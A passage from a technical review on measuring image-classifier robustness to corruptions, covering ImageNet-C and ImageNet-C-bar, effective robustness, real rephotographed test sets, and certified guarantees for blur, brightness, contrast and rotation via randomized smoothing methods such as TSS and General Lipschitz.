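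A score after adaptation measures something different from the standard score because an adapting network's label for an image, unlike a fixed network's, also depends on the images that came before. The same photograph can be labeled "fire engine" after a run of foggy pictures and "tow truck" after a run of noisy ones. As the earlier results for EATA showed, accuracy can change by more than ten points with the composition of the stream. An adapted score is useful for a roadside camera that may spend hours in fog. It is much less useful for a service that receives single pictures from many different phones, because consecutive pictures need not share a corruption. The definitions of worst-case and certified accuracy also assume a fixed $f$, so an adapting network would need new definitions.

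### Training images that resemble the test images

A network can do well on a corruption because its training included something similar. Researchers usually guard against this by removing the test corruptions from their augmentations, but Mintun and colleagues showed that this is not enough. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, each with one kind of simple alteration, by overlaying several randomly altered copies of each training image. They then tested the networks on motion blur, which none had seen in training. The networks trained with shifting, shearing or rotation made clearly fewer errors than one trained on clean images, whereas those trained with colour changes did not. Shifting helped because several overlaid copies of a shifted image look like a blur.

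To measure this kind of resemblance, Mintun and colleagues described every alteration $t$ by its average effect inside a network:

$$\phi(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h(t(x))-h(x)\big].$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of values in the last hidden layer of a network trained without special augmentation. Two alterations count as similar if they move these values in similar ways, even if their algorithms have nothing in common. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then

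$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\lVert\phi(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[\phi(c)]\big\rVert_2,$$

where $A$ is a sample of 100,000 alterations that the method produces and the expectation is over random versions of the corruption.

The formula uses the closest alteration rather than the average one because a few similar training images are enough to keep errors low. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images were noisy. A distance between averages grew steadily as the share of noisy images fell, so it would have wrongly predicted a steady rise in errors.

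They then trained a network with each of the 512 possible combinations of nine simple augmentations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between error and the distance from augmentation to corruption was above 0.6, so closer augmentations generally gave fewer errors. Brightness was one of the exceptions. The distance measure is based on a neural network and can fail to reflect a resemblance that people would notice.

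Mintun and colleagues then built ImageNet-C-bar, a test set of unfamiliar corruptions. They created 30 new corruptions, kept ten that were very different from those in ImageNet-C, and chose severities that gave an ordinarily trained network about the same error on both sets. They fixed the selection procedure before looking at the results for the augmentation methods. The table shows top-1 errors, and the last two columns give the improvement over the baseline in percentage points.

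| Training of ResNet-50 | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

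Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to square patches of the training images. It looks as good as AugMix on ImageNet-C, but it loses most of its gain on the unfamiliar corruptions. AugMix keeps about 60% of its gain, probably because it alters images in more varied ways. The last row comes from a downloaded network with different training settings, so its gains are not due to augmentation alone.

For five networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation, error on the new set ranged from 3.4 points lower to 1.1 points higher. This suggests that the new set is not simply harder.

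The size of the effect depends heavily on the ten corruptions chosen. One of them, a pattern of dark dots, resembles impulse noise, although the distance formula gives a large distance between the two. Without that corruption and the checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the baseline's 57.4%. AugMix still improves on the baseline by about three points.

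Familiarity is still useful. Mintun and colleagues found that robustness carries over between alterations that look alike, and that adding unrelated alterations does little harm. Training on overlaid copies helps with motion blur, which benefits a user with a shaking camera whatever the reason. But it is a mistake to present such a result as evidence about corruptions in general.

### How much comes from clean accuracy

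The relative mCE subtracts each network's clean error, but it also has weaknesses. Another approach is to predict a network's corruption score from its clean accuracy, then compare the prediction with the actual score. The difference, usually measured in accuracy, is called effective robustness.

The results of Yang and colleagues allow a rough calculation. Four ordinarily trained networks (MobileNetV2, VGG-19, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50) have clean accuracies between 71.4% and 78.3%. A straight line fitted to their scores gives

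$$\text{expected mCE}\approx 239.3-2.14\,a,$$

where $a$ is the clean accuracy in per cent. Each extra point of clean accuracy goes with an mCE about two points lower.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Expected mCE | Actual mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with label smoothing | 76.6% | 75.2 | 75.2 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 76.2% | 76.1 | 72.8 |
| ResNet-50 with Mixup | 76.7% | 75.0 | 71.7 |
| ResNet-50 with TriAug | 76.7% | 75.0 | 70.3 |
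| ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe | 80.7% | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| ConvNeXt-base with a modern training recipe | 84.0% | 59.4 | 53.6 |

The modern recipe lowers ResNet-50's mCE by ten points, from 76.7 to 66.5, and the line predicts all of that from the higher clean accuracy. AugMix lowers it by only four points, but the line predicts less than half of that. The line is weak evidence because it is fitted to only four points, and the last two networks lie outside their range. Still, the calculation shows why a network's mCE can improve a lot without the network becoming less sensitive to corruption.

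For the largest networks, clean accuracy explains much less of the difference in corruption scores. SigLIP 2 is slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on clean images, yet its mCE is ten points higher. DINOv2 and PEcore differ by two points in clean accuracy, and the more accurate one appears to lose more under corruption, though their losses are too close to rank after a rough conversion. Something in the DINO networks' training seems to help specifically with corrupted images, but these scores alone cannot identify it.

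As in the earlier example of relative corruption error, a network whose corruption score improves only because its clean accuracy is higher can still be the better choice. The source of the improvement matters when judging a paper's claim that its method improves robustness itself.

### Synthetic corruptions and real cameras

The standard corruptions are simple formulas, so a network might cope with them and still fail on real photographs. More realistic synthetic sets test part of this concern. Yang and colleagues ran the same networks on ImageNet-C and on the ImageNet version of 3D Common Corruptions, which takes account of the distance to each object. Apart from a tie on ImageNet-C, the eleven networks that don't use Yang and colleagues' own method rank in the same order on both sets, so the more realistic geometry made no difference to choosing among them. The order did change on ImageNet-C-bar,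 which uses unfamiliar corruptions. TriAug ranks third on ImageNet-C but sixth there.

Photographs taken with a real camera are a stronger test. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses two collections of rephotographed ImageNet pictures. ImageNet-ES contains photographs of the pictures on a screen, taken under 54 conditions, and its successor, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, contains photographs of prints, taken under 162 conditions. Both start from the same 1,000 originals, so researchers can compare how a classifier handles a synthetic corruption and a real recapture of the same picture.

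Wei and colleagues asked whether synthetic corruptions can show which pictures are worth photographing when time is limited. They gave each of 44 classifiers 18 corrupted copies of every picture, made with nine corruptions at severities 2 and 4. For each picture $x$ that a classifier labelled correctly when clean, they calculated the average probability of the correct label $y$,

$$U(x)=\frac{1}{18}\sum_{j=1}^{18}p\big(y\mid c_j(x)\big),$$

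and treated pictures with a low $U$ as the most likely to fail.

Under mild conditions, where the classifiers averaged at least 40% accuracy, photographing the 20% of pictures ranked riskiest using the corruptions would have found 67% of the failures on screens and 45% of those on prints. A random 20% would find about 20%. Much of this advantage comes from identifying pictures that are already difficult. Ranking pictures by the classifier's confidence on the clean image finds 58% and 36%, so the corruptions add about nine points. The corruptions also did better than 18 milder alterations, such as geometric changes, which found 60% and 37%.

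To check that the scores carried information about individual pictures rather than only about their classes, Wei and colleagues gave each picture the score of another picture of the same class. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen failure is ranked as riskier than a randomly chosen success, where 0.5 is chance. This probability fell from about 0.85 to 0.55 on screens and from about 0.80 to 0.58 on prints.

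The original scores reached only 0.51 under the most extreme print conditions, where average accuracy was below 20%. Moderate synthetic corruptions are evidently almost no help in predicting which pictures a classifier will still recognize in a very bad photograph.

Predicting the accuracy of a whole classifier was also difficult. Wei and colleagues used clean accuracy and results on synthetic corruptions to predict accuracy under mild real conditions. The average error was 2.9 points for screens and 3.4 for prints. Adding statistics that linked the classifier's predictions on the clean and corrupted versions of each picture reduced the error for prints to about 2.3 points but slightly increased it for screens. Many published improvements on ImageNet-C are no larger than two or three points, so a small gain on that benchmark is poor evidence of a gain with a real camera.

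These experiments cannot reproduce blur that varies with depth, because they rephotograph a flat screen or print, which puts the whole scene at one distance from the lens. Nobody had yet checked whether people could still recognise the rephotographed objects, so some of the classifiers' apparent failures may be on pictures that people couldn't recognise either.

Mintun and colleagues note that two earlier studies disagreed about whether gains on synthetic corruptions carry over to real ones. They suggest that gains carry over when the synthetic and real corruptions look alike. This could explain the disagreement, because the two studies used different collections. They did not test the idea on real photographs, but it fits the results for rephotographed pictures, where synthetic corruptions were informative under mild conditions but not extreme ones.

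Synthetic corruptions remain useful because they change one thing at a time. If accuracy falls on foggy street photographs, the cause may be the fog, the darker light or the different mix of vehicles on the road. ImageNet-C keeps the scene and label and changes only the corruption. Rerunning it also takes very little effort, and anyone can check the result on the same files if they have been kept. Wei and colleagues did not store the random seeds for their synthetic images, so generating them again may not reproduce every pixel.

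### Images that no longer show their subject

All these scores treat the original label as correct, however strong the corruption. If a photo of a fire engine is so corrupted that nobody can recognise it, a classifier that gives it another label has not made a meaningful mistake.

Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) left out whole corruptions because of a similar concern. *Know What You do Not Know* tested how well models that answer questions about pictures judge their own certainty. It excluded zoom blur and motion blur because they may change the meaning of a picture, but kept defocus blur, Gaussian noise and JPEG compression.

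The risk that a corruption changes the correct answer matters more for questions about an image than for labels. Streaks can make a parked car look as if it is moving, which changes the answer to "What is happening here?" but not the label "car". With zoom blur, the subject's position also matters, since a large dog in the middle is easy to recognise at a strength that smears a small bird near the edge. Dropping the whole corruption family therefore removes many images that are still recognisable.

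Illegible images cannot account for most of the errors that older networks made on ImageNet-C. If a classifier labels a corrupted image correctly, the image usually still contains enough information for the label, and DINOv3's mCE corresponds to an accuracy of about 84% over all corruptions and severities, only about four points below its clean accuracy. The earlier experiment, in which brief training on blurred images restored most of VGG-16's accuracy, also suggests that most of the blurred images were still legible.

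This limit is loose at severity 5, the highest level. If all of DINOv3's added errors occurred there, an average loss of four points would mean a loss of about 20 points at that level. A correct label is also imperfect evidence that the object is visible, since a classifier may guess "fire engine" from a street and a patch of red. *VLM-RobustBench* addresses a similar problem in models that also receive text and can sometimes answer from the wording of the question. One of its measures compares the damage from a corruption with how much the picture had contributed to the model's answers.

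Human accuracy on the same images would show more directly how low the error can go, but ImageNet-C does not include it. The earlier observations about noisy photographs and MNIST-C digits do not give a human error rate for zoom blur at severity 5. An mCE of zero is therefore a mathematical target that even a perfect observer may be unable to reach.

Strong corruptions are still useful in the test because they separate classifiers that all do well at mild severities. They make some images illegible, but every classifier is tested on the same images, so the illegible ones affect the absolute error more than the comparison between two classifiers, unless one is better at guessing from the background.

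### What an evaluator can add

An evaluator can check for familiarity by listing every alteration used in training and then testing on corruptions that resemble none of them. Mintun and colleagues recommend dividing corruption types into validation and test sets, just as one divides images. The four extra corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C do not work well for this because they look too much like the main 15. Gaussian blur, for instance, is a poor check on a method tuned to defocus blur. If computing time allows, a more direct check is to retrain the network without the alteration most similar to the test corruption. For example, if the gain on motion blur disappears when random shifts are left out of training, the shifts were responsible for it.

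To separate a robustness gain from higher clean accuracy, the evaluator needs results from several ordinary networks tested on the same files. The evaluator can then fit a line like the one above to those results and report how far the new network lies from it. The comparison networks' clean accuracies should range from below the new network's to above it, so that the line does not have to be extrapolated.

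Even a few hundred photographs from real cameras are useful if the evaluator draws two samples. A random sample gives an estimate of how often the classifier fails. A second sample, of the photographs with the lowest $U$, provides more failures to examine. Because failures are overrepresented in the second sample, the evaluator should not report its failure rate as the classifier's error rate.

A small test with people can identify illegible images. In an invented example, people recognise the subject in 170 of 200 pictures at severity 5. The classifier labels 150 of the 200 correctly, including 145 of the 170. Its accuracy is 75% on all the pictures but 85% on the legible ones. The five correct labels on illegible pictures may come from lucky guesses or background clues. People must see the corrupted pictures before the clean ones, because already knowing that a picture shows a fire engine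 makes the engine easier to recognise.

It also helps to store the prediction for every image, clean and corrupted, not just the totals. Wei and colleagues show that the drop in accuracy equals the share of images whose predictions change from right to wrong minus the share that change from wrong to right. A drop of 5 points could mean that 5% of predictions became wrong and none became right, or that 15% became wrong and 10% became right. The classifier is far less stable in the second case, but the drop is the same.

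Stored confidence values can also reveal differences that a top-1 error rate does not show. Wei and colleagues set a confidence threshold for each classifier so that it accepted about 80% of its answers on clean images. On the rephotographed pictures, the same thresholds accepted 53% of answers for screens and 19% for prints, averaged over all conditions. Of the accepted answers, 10.5% were wrong for screens and 19.0% for prints. A system that sends uncertain pictures to a person would therefore send most of the prints and still accept many wrong labels.

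## Certifying Gaussian blur, brightness and contrast by random smoothing

Randomized smoothing can rule out failures at untested severities of Gaussian blur, brightness and contrast, which none of these checks can do. It converts many random tests of one image into a guarantee over a continuous range of severities. The guarantee is statistical, and it applies to a new classifier built from the original network, not to the network itself.

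### Smoothing with pixel noise

Randomized smoothing began as a defence against adversarial pixel noise. It starts from any network $f$, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier $g$ adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value and returns the label that $f$ is most likely to give:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_y\ \mathbb{P}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)=y\big],\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

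Let $p_A$ be the probability of the leading label and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. A small change $\delta$ to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, but the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, so the probabilities can only change gradually. In the worst case, the boundaries between labels are flat and at right angles to the change. The leading probability then falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\lVert\delta\rVert_2/\sigma)$ and the runner-up's rises to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\lVert\delta\rVert_2/\sigma)$. The two become equal when $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ reaches

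$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

which is the certified radius. Nobody can compute $p_A$ and $p_B$ exactly for a large network, so in practice, as *Position* (2025) sets out, the formula takes a lower confidence bound for $p_A$ and an upper one for $p_B$.

If $p_B=1-p_A$, the radius simplifies to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Ford and colleagues used the same expression for linear classifiers. For the smoothed classifier, this radius is guaranteed because flat decision boundaries are the worst case.

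The proof uses only the labels that $f$ returns, which *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* calls the black-box property, so the method applies to any classifier. The base classifier still has to recognise noisy images, or $p_A$ will be low. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that smoothed classifiers tend to perform poorly for this reason, and that the usual remedy is to train the base classifier on noisy images.

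Smoothing with pixel noise gives almost no protection against corruptions, because even mild brightening, as in the earlier CIFAR-10 example, moves the image much farther in ℓ2 distance than the certified radius.

### Moving the randomness to the blur strength

Li and colleagues replace the pixel noise with random amounts of the corruption itself. Their method, transformation-specific smoothing or TSS, uses the smoothed classifier

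$$g(x)=\arg\max_y\ \mathbb{P}\big[f(c(x,\varepsilon))=y\big],$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now a random severity. For Gaussian blur, the severity is the variance of the blur kernel in squared pixels, which the TSS tables call the squared radius. A variance of 16 corresponds to a standard deviation of 4 pixels.

To certify the photograph of a fire engine, an evaluator would do the following:

1. Draw 100,000 blur variances from an exponential distribution with mean 10. Mild blurs are the most common, but a few are very strong.
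2. Blur the photograph by each amount and run the base classifier on every copy.
3. Count the copies labelled "fire engine". Suppose there are 90,300. The true probability may be slightly below 90.3%, so the evaluator calculates a lower bound that holds with 99.9% confidence, which is about 90.0%. All other labels together then have a probability of at most 10.0%.
4. Convert $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$ into a radius. The formula derived below gives 16.1.

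The smoothed classifier therefore returns "fire engine" for this photograph under every Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of up to 4 pixels. The 99.9% refers to the sampling in steps 1 to 3, which has at most a 0.1% chance of producing a bound that is too high.

### Why Gaussian blurs can be added

The conversion in step 4 works because two Gaussian blurs in a row equal a single Gaussian blur whose variance is the sum of the two. Suppose the photograph arrives already blurred with variance $a$, and the smoothed classifier blurs it again with random variance $\varepsilon$. The base classifier then receives exactly the images it would have received if the sharp photograph had been blurred once with variance $a+\varepsilon$. The corruption therefore shifts the probability distribution of a single number, the blur variance.

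The variances of successive Gaussian blurs add. A blur with variance $a$ multiplies a wave of frequency $\omega$ by $\exp(-2\pi^2\omega^2a)$, and a second blur with variance $b$ multiplies it by $\exp(-2\pi^2\omega^2b)$. The product is $\exp(-2\pi^2\omega^2(a+b))$, which is the factor for a single blur with variance $a+b$.

Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if, for every parameter $a$, there is a function $\gamma_a$ such that

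$$c(c(x,a),b)=c(x,\gamma_a(b))$$

for all images $x$ and parameters $b$. The function must also be one-to-one and smooth, so that the distribution of $\gamma_a(\varepsilon)$ can be calculated from that of $\varepsilon$. If $\gamma_a(b)=a+b$, the transformation is additive. Gaussian blur and brightness are additive. So is shifting the image, provided that the strip left empty is filled by mirroring the picture. With black filling it is not, because shifting back does not restore what left the frame.

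Most blurs are not resolvable. Averaging each pixel with its two neighbours uses the weights (1, 1, 1)/3. Doing this twice gives (1, 2, 3, 2, 1)/9, not the equal weights (1, 1, 1, 1, 1)/5 of a five-pixel average. The disc used for defocus blur is not resolvable either, because applying two discs in a row produces a kernel that is heaviest in the middle, and no single disc has that shape.

The proof for Gaussian blur also assumes a continuous kernel. Image software usually samples the kernel at whole pixels and cuts off its tails, so two successive blurs only approximately equal a single blur with the sum of their variances. The radius formula does not account for this difference. An evaluator who wants the guarantee to hold for real files should check how large the difference is for the blur function in use, especially at very small variances and near the image border.

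### From a probability to a radius

An exponential distribution with rate $\lambda$ has density $\lambda e^{-\lambda z}$ for $z\ge 0$ and mean $1/\lambda$. When the input already has blur $a$, the total blur $a+\varepsilon$ has density $\lambda e^{-\lambda(z-a)}$ for $z\ge a$. Blurs below $a$ cannot occur, and the density of every blur above $a$ is multiplied by $e^{\lambda a}$.

The guarantee has to cover every possible base classifier with the given $p_A$ and $p_B$. In the worst case, as many correct answers as possible lie among the blurs below $a$, where they no longer count. Those blurs originally had a total probability of $1-e^{-\lambda a}$. What remains of $p_A$ grows by the factor $e^{\lambda a}$, so the leading label's new probability is at least

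$$e^{\lambda a}\big(p_A-(1-e^{-\lambda a})\big)=1-e^{\lambda a}(1-p_A).$$

The worst case for the runner-up has all its answers above $a$, which gives a new probability of at most $e^{\lambda a}p_B$. The label stays the same if the lower bound exceeds the upper one:

$$1-e^{\lambda a}(1-p_A)>e^{\lambda a}p_B \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad a<-\frac{\ln(1-p_A+p_B)}{\lambda}.$$

For the fire engine, $\lambda=1/10$ and the radius is $-10\ln 0.2\approx16.1$. At that blur $e^{\lambda a}=5$, so both bounds equal 0.5, as expected at the certified radius.

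The appendix of the TSS paper gives the same formula. The densities in its proof show that $\lambda$ is the rate, although the notation $\text{Exp}(1/\lambda)$ could suggest that it is the mean. Using the mean of 10 for $\lambda$ would give a radius of 0.16, which is a hundred times too small.

For additive parameters with Gaussian smoothing, the radius is the familiar $\frac{\sigma}{2}(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B))$, except that $\sigma$ and the radius are now in units of the parameter. To certify brightness shifts of up to 0.4 with $\sigma=0.4$, the base classifier has to return the leading label on just over 84% of the randomly brightened copies. With several parameters $a_i$ and separate standard deviations $\sigma_i$, the condition becomes

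$$\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i/\sigma_i)^2}<\tfrac12\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

The choice of distribution affects the radius. The next table applies the formulas of Li and colleagues to distributions with a variance of 1, with $p_B=1-p_A$. A folded Gaussian is a Gaussian with its negative values made positive.

| Distribution of the parameter | Radius at $p_A=0.9$ | Radius at $p_A=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
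| Gaussian | 1.28 | 2.33 |
| Laplace | 1.14 | 2.77 |
| Uniform | 1.39 | 1.70 |
| Folded Gaussian | 1.61 | 3.15 |
| Exponential | 1.61 | 3.91 |

The exponential and folded Gaussian distributions produce only positive values, which suits blur because blur cannot be negative. Their guarantees cover only increases in blur and are larger for that reason. Comparing the guarantees of all five distributions assumes that the base classifier is equally accurate under each, which may not be true, so Li and colleagues also tested exponential, uniform and folded Gaussian smoothing for blur at equal variance. The exponential distribution gave the largest average certified radius on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

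The number of samples limits the certified radius. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the 99.9% lower bound on $p_A$ is 0.99993. With a mean of 10, this gives a radius of about 89, the largest any image can have, however easy it is to recognise.

### Brightness and contrast together

Changing brightness and contrast at once is resolvable but not additive. Li and colleagues write the change as $e^k(x+b)$, where $b$ shifts the brightness and $e^k$ scales the contrast. Applying $(k_1,b_1)$ and then $(k_2,b_2)$ gives

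$$e^{k_2}\big(e^{k_1}(x+b_1)+b_2\big)=e^{k_1+k_2}\big(x+b_1+e^{-k_1}b_2\big).$$

When one brightness and contrast change follows another, their contrast parameters add, but the first contrast change rescales the second brightness shift. If an image arrives with its contrast reduced to 80%, the smoothed classifier's random brightness shifts act like shifts 1.25 times as large on the original image. The corruption both moves and stretches the smoothing distribution, so the formula for a simple shift no longer applies.

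TSS handles the stretching and the shift one after the other. If the leading label has a probability of at least $p$ under the original distribution, its probability under the rescaled one is at least

$$\tilde p=\begin{cases}2\,\Phi\big(e^{k}\,\Phi^{-1}(\tfrac{1+p}{2})\big)-1 & \text{if } k\le 0,\\[2pt] 2-2\,\Phi\big(e^{k}\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\tfrac{p}{2})\big) & \text{if } k>0.\end{cases}$$

With $p=0.99$, reducing the contrast to 80% lowers the bound to about 0.961. Raising the contrast to 125% lowers it only to about 0.988, because the random shifts become smaller, and extreme shifts become rarer. The second step is to insert $\tilde p$ into the condition for several Gaussian parameters, using the rescaled standard deviation for brightness.

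A certificate has to cover a whole rectangle of contrast and brightness values, and checking every pair is impossible. Li and colleagues make the condition slightly stricter so that it becomes harder to satisfy as either change grows. If the condition holds for the largest brightness shift at both the greatest increase and the greatest decrease in contrast, it holds for the whole rectangle.

The combination of Gaussian blur, translation, brightness and contrast is also resolvable. If $D$ is the combined size of the last three changes, measured in standard deviations as above, the leading label is safe when

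$$\tilde p>1-e^{-\lambda a}\big(1-\Phi(D)\big).$$

For blur alone, $D=0$ and the condition reduces to the exponential radius. With a mean of 5 and a blur of 10, the base classifier must be right on 93.2% of the copies. Adding other changes with $D=0.9$ raises this to 97.5%.

The proof for brightness and contrast adds the brightness shift before scaling the contrast, but the published results table uses $(1+c)x+b$, which adds the shift afterwards. At 60% contrast, a shift of 0.4 in the table's form equals a shift of 0.667 in the proof's form, so copying the table's values into the proof's formula would certify the wrong range.

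The more important detail in practice is that the guarantee allows pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1, while ordinary image files clip them to that range. A pixel of 0.9 brightened by 0.4 becomes 1.3 in the proof and 1 in a file. Darkening it by 0.4 then restores 0.9 in the proof but gives 0.6 from the file, so brightness with clipping is no longer resolvable by a single parameter. The published brightness certificates therefore don't strictly apply to an overexposed photograph. Li and colleagues left out clipping to match most earlier work, and suggest treating the two clipping points as additional parameters.

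### Rotation and scaling

Rotating an image by 15° twice gives a slightly different picture from rotating it once by 30°, because each rotation has to estimate new pixel values from their neighbours. Scaling has the same problem. Li and colleagues call such transformations differentially resolvable, which means that a resolvable transformation can bridge the gap between any two versions of the image. Adding pixel values always works as the bridge:

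$$c(x,a)=c(x,a_i)+\big(c(x,a)-c(x,a_i)\big).$$

The image rotated by any angle $a$ differs by a small pixel change from the image rotated by a nearby sampled angle $a_i$. Smoothing with ordinary pixel noise guarantees robustness to small pixel changes, so it can cover the angles between the sampled ones.

To certify a range of angles, an evaluator rotates the image by $N$ evenly spaced angles $a_1,\dots,a_N$ and certifies each rotated copy with pixel noise. Every copy must get the same label. Let $R$ be the smallest of the $N$ certified radii. The evaluator then needs the greatest distance from any rotated image in the range to the nearest sampled one:

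$$M=\max_{a}\ \min_{i}\ \lVert c(x,a)-c(x,a_i)\rVert_2 .$$

If $M<R$, every angle in the range is certified. With noise of $\sigma=0.5$ and a probability of at least 0.99 at every sampled angle, $R$ is 1.16, so every rotated image must be less than 1.16 from the nearest sample.

Computing $M$ exactly would again require checking infinitely many angles, so TSS bounds it using a second, finer grid between each pair of sampled angles and a bound $L$ on how fast the squared distance can change with the angle. If two neighbouring points on the fine grid are $h$ apart and have squared distances $u$ and $v$, the squared distance at any angle between them cannot exceed $(u+v)/2+Lh/2$. The published formula adds $Lh$ instead of $Lh/2$, which is valid but more cautious than necessary.

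The fine grid takes little compute because it only requires rotating the image and comparing pixels. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues report using 556 sampled angles with 200 finer steps in each gap, and computing the bound in less than two seconds per image. Without the fine grid, the same precision would have required running the smoothed classifier at roughly 111,000 angles. The bound doesn't depend on the network, so an evaluator can compute it once for a test set and reuse it for other networks.

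Rotation also pushes the corners of an image out of the frame. TSS avoids the resulting jumps in pixel values by blacking out everything outside the largest centred circle, which removes about 21% of a square image. The rotation certificates apply to images cropped this way.

In principle, the same approach works for any corruption that changes pixel values continuously as its severity increases, including defocus blur. It would need a bound $L$ for that corruption, and the pixel noise would reduce accuracy. GSmooth instead uses a network trained to approximate the corruption.

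### What TSS certifies

Li and colleagues tested 500 randomly chosen images from each test set. They used 100,000 random copies per image for resolvable transformations and up to 10,000 per sampled angle or scale for the others, with an error probability of 0.1%. They trained the base classifiers on randomly altered images and penalised differences between the outputs for different copies of the same image.

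| Transformation | CIFAR-10 range | Clean | Certified | ImageNet range | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | variance up to 16 | 76.2% | 63.6% | variance up to 36 | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| Brightness | ±40% | 87.8% | 87.0% | ±40% | 72.2% | 70.0% |
| Brightness and contrast | ±40% each | 86.8% | 82.4% | ±40% each | 72.2% | 61.4% |
| Translation | up to 20 pixels | 87.0% | 80.8% | up to 100 pixels | 73.0% | 50.0% |
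| Blur, translation, brightness and contrast | variance up to 1, 5 pixels, ±10% | 77.6% | 58.2% | variance up to 10, 10 pixels, ±20% | 61.6% | 32.8% |
| Rotation | ±30° | 82.6% | 63.6% | ±30° | 46.2% | 30.4% |
| Scaling | ±30% | 79.8% | 58.8% | ±30% | 50.8% | 26.4% |

With 500 images, each percentage has a sampling error of up to about four points either way. Each row is for a different smoothing method, and several are for separately trained networks, so no single classifier has all these guarantees.

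The certified Gaussian blurs are strong compared with the defocus blurs in standard benchmarks. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 6 pixels spreads light as widely as a disc with a radius of 12 pixels, slightly more than the heaviest defocus blur in ImageNet-C. On CIFAR-10, the certified limit of 4 pixels corresponds to a disc with a radius of 8 pixels, compared with 1.5 at severity 5 of CIFAR-10-C. These comparisons describe only the amount of blur, because the guarantee does not extend to disc-shaped blur.

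Smoothing for blur lowers clean accuracy considerably. Ordinary networks of the same design reached 88.6% on the CIFAR-10 images and 74.4% on the ImageNet images, 12 and 15 points more than the networks smoothed for blur. This gap contradicts Li and colleagues' statement that they observed no apparent loss of clean accuracy for resolvable transformations, though the statement is fair for brightness. The smoothed classifier randomly blurs even sharp photographs before classifying them, with an average variance of 10 on ImageNet, so most of the copies it classifies have lost their fine detail.

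The smoothed ImageNet classifier is certified for the full range of blur on 87% of the images it labels correctly. A better proof could therefore add at most 7.6 percentage points to the certified accuracy. Any larger improvement would require a base classifier that recognises blurred photographs more often.

Li and colleagues also varied the amount of random blur on ImageNet, using the same distribution for training and smoothing. The second column is calculated from the radius formula.

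| Mean variance of the random blur | Share of copies that must agree to certify a variance of 36 | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.96% | 63.4% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| 20 | 91.7% | 53.2% | 48.4% |

With a mean of 5, the requirement is so strict that no image met it. The network was also trained on very few strong blurs, with fewer than one in a thousand having a variance above 36. With a mean of 20, the requirement is much looser, but the copies are harder to recognise. The best mean depends on the range an evaluator wants to certify, so a certified accuracy of 0% can reflect an unsuitable smoothing distribution rather than a fragile network.

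Certifying one image for blur took 31 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 46 seconds on ImageNet with a single graphics card. Certifying an ImageNet image for rotation took about 39 minutes. Ordinary predictions are slower too, because the smoothed classifier runs the base classifier many times for each one.

### General Lipschitz and later work

TSS needs a separate derivation for each combination of transformations. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) replaces these derivations with a numerical procedure that works for any resolvable transformation. The procedure bounds how quickly the smoothed classifier's probabilities can change as the transformation's parameters change.

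Let $u$ be the total probability of all wrong labels, and let the parameters move along a path from no change to the value $\beta$. Suppose $u$ can never grow faster than $p(u)\,g(\beta)$, where $p$ depends only on the current probability and $g$ only on the position along the path. Dividing by $p(u)$ and integrating separates the two. With

$$\xi(u)=\int\frac{du}{p(u)},\qquad \hat g(\beta)=\int_0^1 g(\beta(t))\,dt,$$

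the value of $\xi(u)$ can rise by at most $\hat g(\beta)$ along the path. The label is safe as long as $u$ stays below one half, so the condition is

$$\hat g(\beta)<\xi(\tfrac12)-\xi(u_0),$$

where $u_0$ is the probability of a wrong label before any change. For an additive parameter with Gaussian smoothing, $\xi(u)=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(u)$ and the condition gives the usual radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. For more complicated combinations, the procedure estimates $p$ and $g$ by sampling and searching for the base classifier whose probabilities would change fastest.

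This estimate is a weak point because the 99.9% confidence covers only the sampling of the class probabilities. Korzh and colleagues do not study the error in the numerical estimates of $\xi$ and $\hat g$, though they say that more samples can reduce it to any desired level. Unless someone also bounds that error, the result is a very good approximation to a certificate rather than a complete one. TSS avoids this error for the transformations it covers because its conversion formulas are exact.

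The experiments used a ResNet-50, 500 ImageNet images and 1,000 random copies per image. The last column gives the TSS results as Korzh and colleagues list them.

| Transformation | Range | General Lipschitz | TSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast and brightness | contrast 50% to 200%, brightness ±0.4 | 34% | 28% |
| Brightness and translation | brightness ±0.2, 56 pixels in each direction | 26% | 2% |
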